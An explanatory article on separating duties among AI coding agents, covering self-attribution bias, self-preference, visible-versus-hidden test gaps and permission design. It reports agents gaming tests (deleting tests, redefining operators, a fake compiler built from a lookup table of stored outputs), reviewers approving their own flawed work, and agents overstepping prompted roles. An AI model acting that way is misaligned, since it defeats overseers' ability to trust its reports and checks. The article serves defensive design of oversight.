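# How role restrictions and workspace isolation keep AI agents from validating their own work

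## What self-validation is and where the remedies come from

Self-validation is accepting work based on evidence that its producer made, chose or judged. Programmers have always been able to approve their own code this way, but the issue has become more pressing with AI agents, which can write a program, test it and declare it finished before any person has looked at it. Organisations that use such agents now often divide the work among several of them and restrict what each can do, see, change and pass on. These restrictions draw on two older practices: the separation of duties in accounting and computer security, and the independent verification of critical software.

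### An agent that builds, tests and reports

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model requests a file or a command, the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. The model's context is the text it has before it at any moment, including its instructions, the earlier conversation and tool results.

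Tool permissions determine which of an agent's requests the surrounding software will carry out. For example, an agent may be allowed to read files but not change them. A sandbox is a closed-off environment, such as a container with its own file system, that limits what a running command can reach. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that none of these controls belongs to the language model alone, and that sandboxes contain only some side effects. When several agents work together, an orchestrator, which can be an ordinary program or another agent, starts them, assigns their tasks and decides what happens next.

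Suppose a company asks an agent to build a payment service from a written specification. The specification requires that retrying a payment never create a second transaction, because apps resend requests when a phone loses its connection. The agent reads the specification, writes the code and twenty tests, fixes two failures, and reports that the service is ready. All twenty tests pass, but none of them retries a payment. Later a customer's connection drops, the app retries, and the service charges the customer twice.

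*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) uses the same defect (a timeout, a retry and two stored transactions) to illustrate what an independent check should report. The problem was the evidence, because the agent wrote the tests, decided which behaviour they would cover, and read the result as success. The agent broke no rule and stayed within its permissions, and a sandbox would have made no difference.

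Sion and April describe the process formally. The agent forms an interpretation Ŝ of the specification S. It derives both the program P and a set of tests T from Ŝ, then revises until P passes T and any tests that came with the task. That pass is the signal to release the software. If Ŝ differs from S, P can pass T while both are wrong, because both reflect the same misunderstanding. Even if Ŝ equals S, T covers only the behaviour the agent had in mind. For example, the payment service might handle retries correctly today without a test for them, so a later change could break retries while all twenty tests still passed.

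The agent that makes the work is the producer, and an agent that judges it is a reviewer, or a verifier if it writes or runs tests. Adding a reviewer does not automatically end self-validation, because the producer may still choose the evidence. This happens when the orchestrator gives a second agent the log of twenty passing tests and a summary in which the producer states that retries are covered, and the second agent approves the work on that basis.

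A related problem is contamination, the spread of one agent's errors or framing into another agent's work through shared files, memory or messages. The producer in the example might leave a note in a shared project file saying that the app filters out duplicate requests. A reviewer that reads the note may skip the check, and an agent building the refund service may rely on it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents forward, summarise and amplify messages and store them in shared memory, so that one local failure can become a failure of the whole system. Most of the work it surveys concerns deliberate attacks, but accidental errors can spread through the same channels.

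Four restrictions address these problems. Permissions, the simplest form of role restriction, limit which tools an agent can use based on its role, so that a reviewer can read the code but not edit it. Limits on the reviewer's view keep the producer's reasoning out of the reviewer's context. The simplest way to do this is fresh-context review, which takes place in a new session without the conversation that produced the work. Workspace isolation gives agents separate files, directories or containers, often using Git worktrees, which are separate working directories and branches attached to one repository. Limits on messages control what agents pass to one another, for instance by allowing a list of failed tests but no free-form commentary.

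To test whether a restriction helps, researchers often plant defects, known as seeded faults, and measure the share that a reviewer detects. They also need to count false alarms, such as those from a false oracle, a test that rejects correct behaviour because its author misread the specification or added to it.

### Separation of duties

Accountants divided responsibilities long before computers existed. One employee approves a purchase, another records the delivery and a third pays the invoice, so theft normally requires at least two people to cooperate.

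In computer security the idea goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces the page listing them for a university course. One of the eight, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. If separate people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to Roger Needham in 1973 and give bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. Another principle, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the access needed for the job, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

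In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson brought the accounting rule itself into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care most about keeping their records correct, whereas military security had concentrated on secrecy. Under their model, a person who certifies a procedure for changing data may not also run that procedure, which is close to the rule that a producer may not approve its own work.

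The same idea is now routine in government systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers separation of duties in control AC-5 of its catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). NIST gives the control's purpose as reducing the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", and one of its examples is that staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit. NIST explains that organisations enforce the separation through accounts and access rights, not through instructions alone. Control AC-4 covers information flow. NIST distinguishes where information can travel from who may access it, which is roughly the difference between limiting agents' messages and limiting their permissions.

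### Independent verification

Separation of duties guards mainly against abuse. Independent verification and validation, a practice from critical software engineering, is meant to catch the mistakes that competent and honest developers overlook in their own work.

The standard definitions come from IEEE 1012, and NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) repeats them. Verification establishes whether a product conforms to its requirements. Validation establishes, among other things, whether it solves the right problem and meets its users' needs. For the payment service, verification would mean comparing the code with the line about retries, and validation would mean checking whether the specification left out something customers need. The "validation" in self-validation covers both. Practitioners have long conflated the two, as a committee on Space Shuttle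 software observed in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*.

The committee assessed independence along three dimensions, which also appear in IEEE 1012. The following table shows how Sion and April adapt them to agents.

| Independence | Human verification team (National Academies) | Verifying agent (Sion and April) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Its members took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where practical | It does not share the producer's conversation, reasoning or artefacts, and may use a different model |
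| Managerial | It belongs to an outside organisation and decides what to test, how and when | The producer's orchestration loop does not start, configure or stop it |
| Financial | An outside organisation controls its budget | Its objective is not tied to the producer's success |

Real arrangements meet these conditions to different degrees. On the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one verified it, which satisfied all three. The National Academies place the embedded team at the other end of the range, because it reports to the same managers as the developers, uses the same checklists and attends the same meetings. An embedded team gives quick feedback, but it is open to peer pressure and may unconsciously approve a faulty group decision. A reviewing agent is in much the same position if it takes its instructions from the producer's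 orchestrator and works from the producer's files.

The evidence that independence works for human teams comes mainly from experience. NASA says that new analysis methods, tools and perspectives exposed problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. The Air Force told the Shuttle committee that independent teams had found errors that would otherwise have been missed. Both accounts come from organisations that run such programmes, and neither includes a comparison group. The Air Force also reported the drawback that findings took longer to reach the developers when a team was further from daily development.

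Partly for this reason, the standards require more independence where failure would do more harm. IEEE's *Standard for System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (IEEE 1012, 2016 edition) sets its requirements by integrity level. According to Sion and April, DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, also requires more verification and more independence as the potential harm increases. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* requirement applies only to certain categories of project and any others that senior management selects.

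### Which of the human reasons apply to agents

Many of the reasons that apply to humans concern motives. An employee may be tempted by money, may not want to embarrass a colleague, or may fear that a critical finding will lose the company a contract. A human reviewer can also lose their job for signing off on bad work. None of this applies directly to a language model, which has no salary, colleagues or career.

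Some of these pressures have counterparts in AI agents. If an agent's loop ends when the tests pass, the tests act as a reward, and a program can pass them without meeting the specification. Sion and April cite experiments in which coding agents modified or circumvented tests that conflicted with the specification, and others in which language models favoured their own output when acting as judges. A verifier whose reward depends on a passing result has a similar problem to a team whose budget the developer controls.

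The argument from accidents applies to agents with little change, because least privilege limits the harm from a mistaken command whether a person or a model issued it. A fresh viewpoint is also valuable, and it may be easier to get with agents. Someone who helped write a program cannot forget how it was written, but an orchestrator can open a new session of the same model with none of that history in its context. The new session then has to read the specification and the code from the beginning, much as an outside team has to learn the system.

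Shared tools are another hazard for both people and agents. If a verification team uses the developer's compilers or simulators, the National Academies advise testing those tools separately so that a shared fault does not hide errors. Agents that work in one repository share far more than a compiler, and may have the same test data, configuration and incomplete tests.

The assumption that two reviewers are separate parties carries over least well to AI agents. Two clerks who want to steal must first agree to do so, and the risk of approaching the wrong colleague deters many. Two sessions of one language model can make the same mistake without any contact, since they share their training. Researchers call errors correlated when two agents err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A second session can therefore formally satisfy a two-person rule while providing less protection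 than a second person would, though how much less has to be measured by experiment.

### How common the problem is

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering managers. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

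In the same survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes in, so the 47% does not mean that nearly half of organisations release code without human review. The quality of that review is less certain, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. If the producer wrote those tests, the last group is largely relying on the producer's evidence.

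These figures warrant caution, partly because CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review. The 47% could also include different arrangements, from an agent rereading its work in the same session to a fresh session with restricted access. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, so many of the organisations can't tell how much harm the practice does.

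Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artefacts describing agent systems, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each one, they recorded whether a reader could see that the checker was independent of the component that had acted. To count as independent, the checker had to be separate from that component or use meaningfully different evidence. A second call to the same model did not automatically count. Four artefacts clearly met the standard, 36 met it partially, 20 were unclear, two showed that independence was absent, and for one the question did not apply. By comparison, 40 artefacts made the agents' access to tools clear, and 37 made their activity records clear.

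The audit gives good reason to think that public descriptions of agents cover what the agents do in much more detail than who checks their work. Shi and DiFranzo chose artefacts with enough technical detail to inspect, so a general lack of detail is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the sample is not representative, one person did all the coding, and many of the papers were not written to describe safeguards. Companies may also have controls that they do not publish. The count therefore cannot show what share of systems in use have an independent validator, or whether the four visible validators catch errors. Artefacts in the large partial group commonly mentioned tests, critics or human review but left out what evidence the checker received or when the review took place.

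## Why agents approve their own work

An agent may approve its own faulty work because it judged the work badly or because it judged sensibly from poor evidence. Experiments have found that language models rate work more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own, and that they sometimes choose their own answer over a better one from another model. Poor evidence can mislead even an impartial reviewer, because faulty software can pass the tests that its producer wrote or worked towards. A new session may correct a lenient rating but does not supply a missing test, so the cause matters when choosing a restriction.

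### Leniency towards work in the same conversation

The software that runs a conversation with a language model labels each turn as coming from the user or from the model (the "assistant"). When an agent writes a patch (a set of changes to existing code), the patch appears in an assistant turn. If the user then asks in the same session whether the patch is correct, the model has to rate text labeled as its own output.

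Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how this affects the rating. They use the term self-attribution bias for a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model itself took it. They compared three arrangements:

- **New context:** the action appears in a user turn at the start of a fresh conversation, and the model rates it.
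- **Previous turn:** the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it within a single response.

The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. One set of tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that check whether a patch resolves them. The researchers picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. Each model wrote a patch and rated its correctness out of ten, and the researchers compared the rating with the SWE-bench test results.

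The researchers summarised the ratings using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation of good patches from bad ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous assistant turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The ratings therefore misordered about 1 pair in 100 in a new context and about 11 in 100 in the same turn.

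Most of this loss came from the failing patches, which a reviewer most needs to judge strictly. Their ratings rose under self-attribution, while the ratings of passing patches changed less.

In a second coding experiment, the researchers planted repository comments that appeared to come from a maintainer and asked for insecure code, such as database queries open to injection attacks. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so every patch contained a vulnerability, and asked the model whether to approve each one. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. In a simulation where an assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times rarer.

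Merely stating who wrote the work had little effect. When models rated an insecure patch in a new context, the average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Two other tests of stated authorship broadly agree. *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter article, describes giving two coding agents 25 Python snippets with randomly assigned author labels, and finds no meaningful evidence that either agent favoured code labelled as its own company's. Anthropic tested whether its models rate transcripts more favourably when told that Claude wrote them. The effect was under 0.2 points out of ten for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed measurable favouritism, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.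 Telling an agent that a colleague wrote the patch is therefore unlikely to help if the patch stays in the agent's own turn.

The bias was also strongest when a model rated output that it had actually produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Sonnet's own. A reviewing prompt that developers test on a stored set of patches can therefore look reliable and then perform worse on the agent's own work.

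Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code and found no consistent change in the bias.

These results come from short, simple tasks. The researchers did not study sessions of many turns, or sessions in which software has compressed the earlier conversation into a summary. Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not on all of them, and the effect was weaker and less consistent in essay and question-answering tasks. A simple remedy is to move the work into a new context, which removes the cue that causes the leniency. The main drawback is the extra computation, since a follow-up question in the same session can reuse what the software has already computed. The results don't show how much a fresh context helps in full code review, where the reviewer has to find the faults as well as rate the patch.

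### The self-correction blind spot

A related experiment shows that a model can recognize that an answer is wrong and still fail to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as a statement that 1 + 1 is 3, to mistakes in multi-step mathematics.

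Tsui measures the blind spot by comparing how often the model reaches the correct answer in the two versions:

Blind spot = 1 − (share correct with the error in the model's turn ÷ share correct with the error in the user's turn)

A blind spot of 0 means that the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user and 42.7% of the time when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. The average across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

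The blind spot appears to come largely from training. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in the example answers that developers use to train models. Most of the ordinary datasets contained almost none, because people prefer polished answers, whereas datasets generated by reasoning models contained many. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training, which means the models already had the knowledge they needed to correct such errors.

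Newer models show much less of this blind spot when they reason before answering. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 had a blind spot of 11% on the trivial questions and slightly below zero on the two harder sets, meaning it did marginally better with errors in its own turn. Qwen3 models still showed the blind spot with their reasoning mode switched off. Tsui also found an average blind spot of 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from May 2025. Outsiders cannot insert text into the model's turn with most commercial models, so the test is hard to repeat on the strongest systems.

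When Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict on a finished action, reasoning models were still lenient toward their own actions. Tsui's test doesn't show that reasoning models can safely approve their own work, because it lets a model keep working on a problem and change course before it finishes.

The 64.5% figure is also a poor guide to how many real mistakes a new context would catch, because it comes from planted errors. Tsui separately took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models in a user turn. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Some of the remaining errors were probably too hard for the models to correct wherever they appeared.

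### Preference for a model's own answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own answer when comparing several. Unlike self-attribution bias, it can appear in a new context with no author named, because a model's output may have a recognisable style. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to judge summaries of news articles and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly.

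Such results are hard to interpret because a model may prefer its own answer for being better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where the correct answer is known. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others, without author labels. Each comparison ran twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position.

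When strong models chose their own answers, they were usually right. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, about 97% of the choices that Qwen2.5-72B made in its own favour were right. Yet when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model's answer is right in 90 of 100 such comparisons and wrong in the other 10, and the model chooses its own answer in 88 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. Then 88 of its 96 choices in its own favour are right, but it has missed 8 of its 10 errors, which are what an agent needs to catch when it reviews its own work.

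A model that chooses its own wrong answer is not necessarily biased, because a model that could not solve a problem may not recognise the correct solution either. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They replaced each of the judge's wrong answers with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose it. They counted as self-preference only the difference between this rate and the rate at which the judge chose its own wrong answers.

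In programming tasks, for instance, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own inferior answer an average probability of 25.8%. Subtracting the probability it gave to other models' inferior answers left 10.3 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 29.6% and 1 point. Across 37,448 comparisons reproducing four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

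The evidence of self-preference was weakest for the news summaries from the 2024 study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries less often than they chose other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 judged which summary was better, so this comparison is less certain than the results for mathematics and code. In several other tasks, models still showed a real preference for their own output, and it tended to be larger in bigger models.

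The two studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and that models trained for long reasoning did best. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased self-preference, especially in Qwen models. Both results could be right if reasoning makes a judge more accurate overall without removing its bias towards its own text. However, Roytburg and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason, so their result may not apply to models trained to do so.

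Favouritism is therefore probably a smaller obstacle to self-review than the early studies suggested. Limited ability matters more. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model's accuracy at writing code correlated strongly with its accuracy at judging code (r = 0.90). An agent therefore reviews least reliably on the tasks where it is most likely to have made a mistake. A new session of the same model has the same limits, and a different model may share some of its errors.

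### Three routes to weak evidence

Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what a model thinks of it, but the result is only as informative as the tests. Sion and April describe three ways a passing suite can mislead.

**The visible tests become the target.** If an agent's loop ends when the tests pass, the agent can special-case the test inputs or implement just enough of each feature to satisfy its test. ImpossibleBench is a set of tasks whose tests contradict the specification. Sion and April report that agents' shortcuts on it ranged from deleting tests to redefining the operators the tests relied on.

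When an agent misreads a specification, its code and tests share the mistake. Suppose a specification allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the agent reads this as 30 days from the order. It writes code that counts from the order date and a test that expects a refund to fail on day 31 after the order. The test passes, even though it would reject a correct program. The agent will not expose the error through more testing as long as it keeps the same interpretation.

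**The producer tests only the cases it considered.** This can happen even when the code is correct. In one service that Sion and April studied, each request carried a key that let the server recognise a repeated request. The specification tied the key to the user, and the agent implemented this correctly in every run but never tested it. When the researchers changed the code to tie the key to the login session instead, all of the agent's tests still passed.

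The misleading effect of visible tests can be measured if somebody keeps a second set of tests hidden from the producer. Sion and April define the evaluation gap over a set of tasks as:

Evaluation gap = Pr[program passes all visible tests] − Pr[program passes all hidden tests]

Suppose an agent builds 20 programs. If 19 pass all their visible tests and 12 pass all their hidden tests, the gap between the two pass rates is 95% − 60%, or 35 percentage points. Someone who relied on the visible tests would think 19 programs were ready when at least 7 of them were not.

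The hidden tests must follow from the same specification as the visible ones, or the gap between their results will exaggerate the problem. In a small pilot by Sion and April, the only gap came from a hidden test that required a particular response to a negative input, which the specification had left open. In their main study, all 15 final programs passed every visible and hidden test, so the gap was zero. They saw untested behaviour, but no optimisation against the tests and no shared misreading of the specification. The absence of those two problems may be because the services were small and precisely specified and the agent was strong.

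### How the gap grows with program size

The results were different for larger programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems from scratch, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and a visible test suite, which it could run as often as its budget allowed. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and a separate hidden suite checked them in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification required every combination, and a reference program passed both suites, so the tasks were possible.

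SpecBench measures the gap for each program by subtracting the share of hidden tests it passes from the share of visible tests it passes. A program that passes 20 of 20 visible tests and 7 of 10 hidden ones has a gap of 30 points. Sion and April count a program as passing only if it passes every test, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

Across about 2,000 runs, nearly all agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden test scores. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, which suggests that later models would do better, but even the strongest model in the study had a gap.

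Zhao and colleagues found that the gap also grew with the size of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. On tasks below 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for single features.

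One agent cheated on the visible tests when asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. It ran the test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same computer, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software managing the run kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

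Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but not together. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, their term for optimising a score at the expense of its purpose. That label is too broad for failures like the database, because the hidden tests were harder than the visible ones and an honest agent of limited ability would also show a gap. In an additional experiment that supports this reading, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. The added tests helped where the agent was able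 to do the work but had lacked the feedback to do it. SpecBench therefore provides stronger evidence that visible tests overstate quality than it does about the cause.

Either way, the result is a reason to doubt self-validation. SpecBench gave agents the visible tests, and passing all of them was still a poor guide to whether the program worked. An agent that chooses its own tests can even more easily get passing results from a program that doesn't work.

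### Matching restrictions to causes

A restriction helps only if it addresses the specific cause of the problem. A reviewer in a new context has no earlier turns of its own to defend, but the producer's test log may still be its only evidence. Limited permissions can stop a producer from editing the tests or reading the hidden ones. They could also have blocked the compiler shortcut, which needed access to GCC, but they would not have made the database features work together.

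The table compares four restrictions. "Hidden tests" are tests that someone other than the producer writes from the specification and hides from the producer. The entries on leniency rest mainly on Khullar and colleagues' experiment. The entries on permissions are inferences from how each cause works, because none of the experiments above varied an agent's permissions.

| Cause of wrongful approval | New context | Different model | Hidden tests | Limited permissions |
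|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards work in the model's own turn | Removes the cue | Largely removes the bias | Avoid it, because the result is not a rating | No effect |
| Preference for the model's own answers | Little effect, since it occurs without author labels | Removes it, unless the models favour similar text | Avoid it | No effect |
| Reviewer lacks the ability to judge the task | No effect | Helps if the other model is more capable | Help if the tests are correct | No effect |
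| Visible tests become the target | Helps only if the reviewer examines the code or adds tests | Same as a new context | Expose it while they stay hidden | Block test editing and some shortcuts |
| Code and tests share a misreading | Helps if the reviewer works from the specification alone | May help further if the models err differently | Expose it if their author reads the specification correctly | No effect, unless they also hide the producer's notes |
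| Producer leaves behaviour untested | Helps if the reviewer writes new tests | May add other cases | Cover only the behaviour they exercise | No effect |

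## Dividing permissions among roles

Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever it concludes about its own work. An agent that builds a payment service may report that the service is finished, but it cannot release the service if the release step requires another agent's approval. This works only if the designer divides permissions so that no agent can both produce the work and supply the evidence for accepting it.

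### Who may do what

A typical division has a producer, a reviewer, an orchestrator and a planner, which turns the specification into tasks. The orchestrator also carries out the release. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran the planner, producer and reviewer in separate containers, so that no single agent could read the full requirements, edit the code and also certify the result. Sion and April also separate production from review and leave the release decision to a person.

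The following table combines the two designs. Neither lists the orchestrator's permissions, so the orchestrator column is inferred from the shortcuts an unrestricted orchestrator could take.

| Permission | Planner | Producer | Reviewer | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the specification | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the original | Only to pass it on |
| Edit the code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Run the code | No | Yes, in its own workspace | Yes, on a separate copy | Only through fixed commands |
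| Write tests | No | Yes, for its own use | Yes, as evidence | No |
| Record a verdict | No | No | Yes | No |
| Release | No | No | No | Only with a recorded verdict and a person's approval |

Each restriction closes a particular shortcut:

| Restriction | Shortcut it closes |
|---|---|
| The planner cannot edit or run code | Dropping a requirement from the plan after finding it hard to implement |
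| The producer cannot change the reviewer's tests | Deleting or weakening a test that fails |
| The producer cannot record a verdict | Declaring the work finished because its own tests pass |
| The reviewer reads the original specification | Approving the code against a summary that leaves out a requirement, such as the line about retries |
| The reviewer cannot edit the code | Repairing a fault and then approving the repair |
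| The reviewer runs a separate copy | Relying on cached results or settings in the producer's workspace |
| The orchestrator cannot edit code or record a verdict | Overriding a rejection to finish the job |
| Release needs both a verdict and a person | Releasing unreviewed work |

The producer can still run its code and write tests, because it needs them to find its own mistakes. The restriction only limits how far others can rely on those tests as evidence that the work is correct.

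In TeamBench, the producer receives a short brief instead of the full requirements. Kim and colleagues did this so that a team could succeed only by sharing information, which suits a test of coordination. Withholding the full requirements prevents none of the shortcuts above, and the brief may omit something the producer needs. Sion and April give the producer the whole specification, which is the better choice when the aim is reliable software.

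### Five principles for independent review

Sion and April use five principles to define what counts as evidence and what the reviewer should do with a fault, which a permission table does not determine.

The first rule is no self-certification, meaning that nothing the producer makes, including its tests, counts as evidence on its own. An organisation following this rule would keep the producer's twenty passing tests as a development aid but would not use them to justify releasing the payment service.

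The reviewer also hides its tests from the producer, which could otherwise write code to satisfy those specific tests, as agents did with the visible tests in SpecBench. When a test fails, the producer receives a counterexample consisting of the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee the program violated. For the payment service, the counterexample would be the retry that charged the customer twice.

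Under the third principle, the reviewer writes its first tests from the specification and freezes them before it sees the implementation, so the producer's interpretation of the specification cannot influence them.

The reviewer does not repair the faults it finds, because a reviewer that writes a fix becomes a second producer, with the same reasons as the first to accept the result. This restriction slows down corrections, since the reviewer must send the work back and wait even when it has traced a fault to one line and the fix is obvious.

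Finally, the reviewer reports what remains uncertain, giving each requirement a status (verified, partially verified, violated or not verified) and describing what the tests left out. In Sion and April's illustration, the reviewer had not checked simultaneous retries across several copies of the payment service, because the test environment did not include them. The report gives no overall trust score because there is no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number.

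A verification contract connects these principles to the specification. It lists the guarantees that the software must meet and the evidence needed for each, and a person approves it before the producer starts work. For a rule that users can read only their own documents, one guarantee is that no request by user A returns a document belonging to user B, whether through direct access, a list, a search or an export. The required evidence includes deliberately breaking the access checks and confirming that the tests fail every time. Because the contract exists before the code, the producer cannot adjust the guarantees to fit what it built.

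Withholding evidence also makes a reviewer's mistakes harder to find. If a test wrongly reports correct behaviour as a fault, the producer sees the complaint but cannot inspect the test. Sion and April therefore allow the producer to reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification, and a person can settle the dispute. Their experiment varied the reviewer's context, model and access to the code but produced no contracts or reports, so those parts of the framework are supported only by argument.

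### How a reviewer can fail each test of independence

Sion and April set three conditions for a reviewer's independence, which are technical, managerial and financial (they call the last "incentive independence"). A reviewer can meet two of these and still fail the third.

An orchestrator might open a new session with a different model but pass on the producer's mistaken note about duplicate requests. This reviewer still lacks technical independence because it has inherited the producer's misunderstanding.

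Suppose the reviewer sees only the specification and the code, but the producer calls it as a tool and limits it to ten tests. The session ends before the reviewer tests the retry logic. The reviewer lacks managerial independence because the producer decided where the review ended, so its report can be accurate and still miss a fault in the retry logic.

A company might also pick the reviewing prompt that lets the most changes through without delay. The resulting reviewer has a clean context, and the producer cannot interfere with it, but it lacks incentive independence because the company selected it for approving changes. Training or the rule that ends the loop can cause the same failure.

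Incentive independence is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Logs and settings can show what entered the reviewer's context and who started the reviewer, but customers of a commercial model usually cannot see what the developer rewarded during training.

### Instructions in the prompt

A developer can enforce a role by writing it into the prompt, by checking each message an agent sends, or by restricting the agent's tools and operating system. Writing a prompt takes the least effort, and a prompt can set limits that file permissions cannot, such as telling an agent to judge a plan without proposing another one. However, the agent can still do what the prompt forbids.

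In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, but between them they still permitted most of the dangerous operations. One model treated a bare request to execute a command as approval. Repeating the same case often produced a different decision. Jing tested commands such as deleting protected files, not how often a reviewer would edit code. Kim and colleagues measured this more directly in TeamBench, counting 256 attempts by reviewers to edit code under prompted roles and 72 under enforced ones, with no detectable difference in the teams' pass rates.

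Prompted roles also change as agents delegate work. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term authority drift for permission that widens as it is delegated. For example, permission only to inspect a configuration file may become permission to edit it by the time the task reaches another agent. When a limit is expressed in ordinary language, each agent that summarises the task can alter the limit without deciding to break it.

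Li and colleagues propose keeping such limits in a signed record outside the conversation and checking it before each critical action. In their example of a team repairing a login fault, the patching agent may write only in the authentication directory, the debugging agent may run tests, and the cleanup agent may remove only temporary files. An attempt to delete the authentication test then fails, even if an earlier message described the job as clearing out irrelevant files. The example illustrates the design and is not an experimental result.

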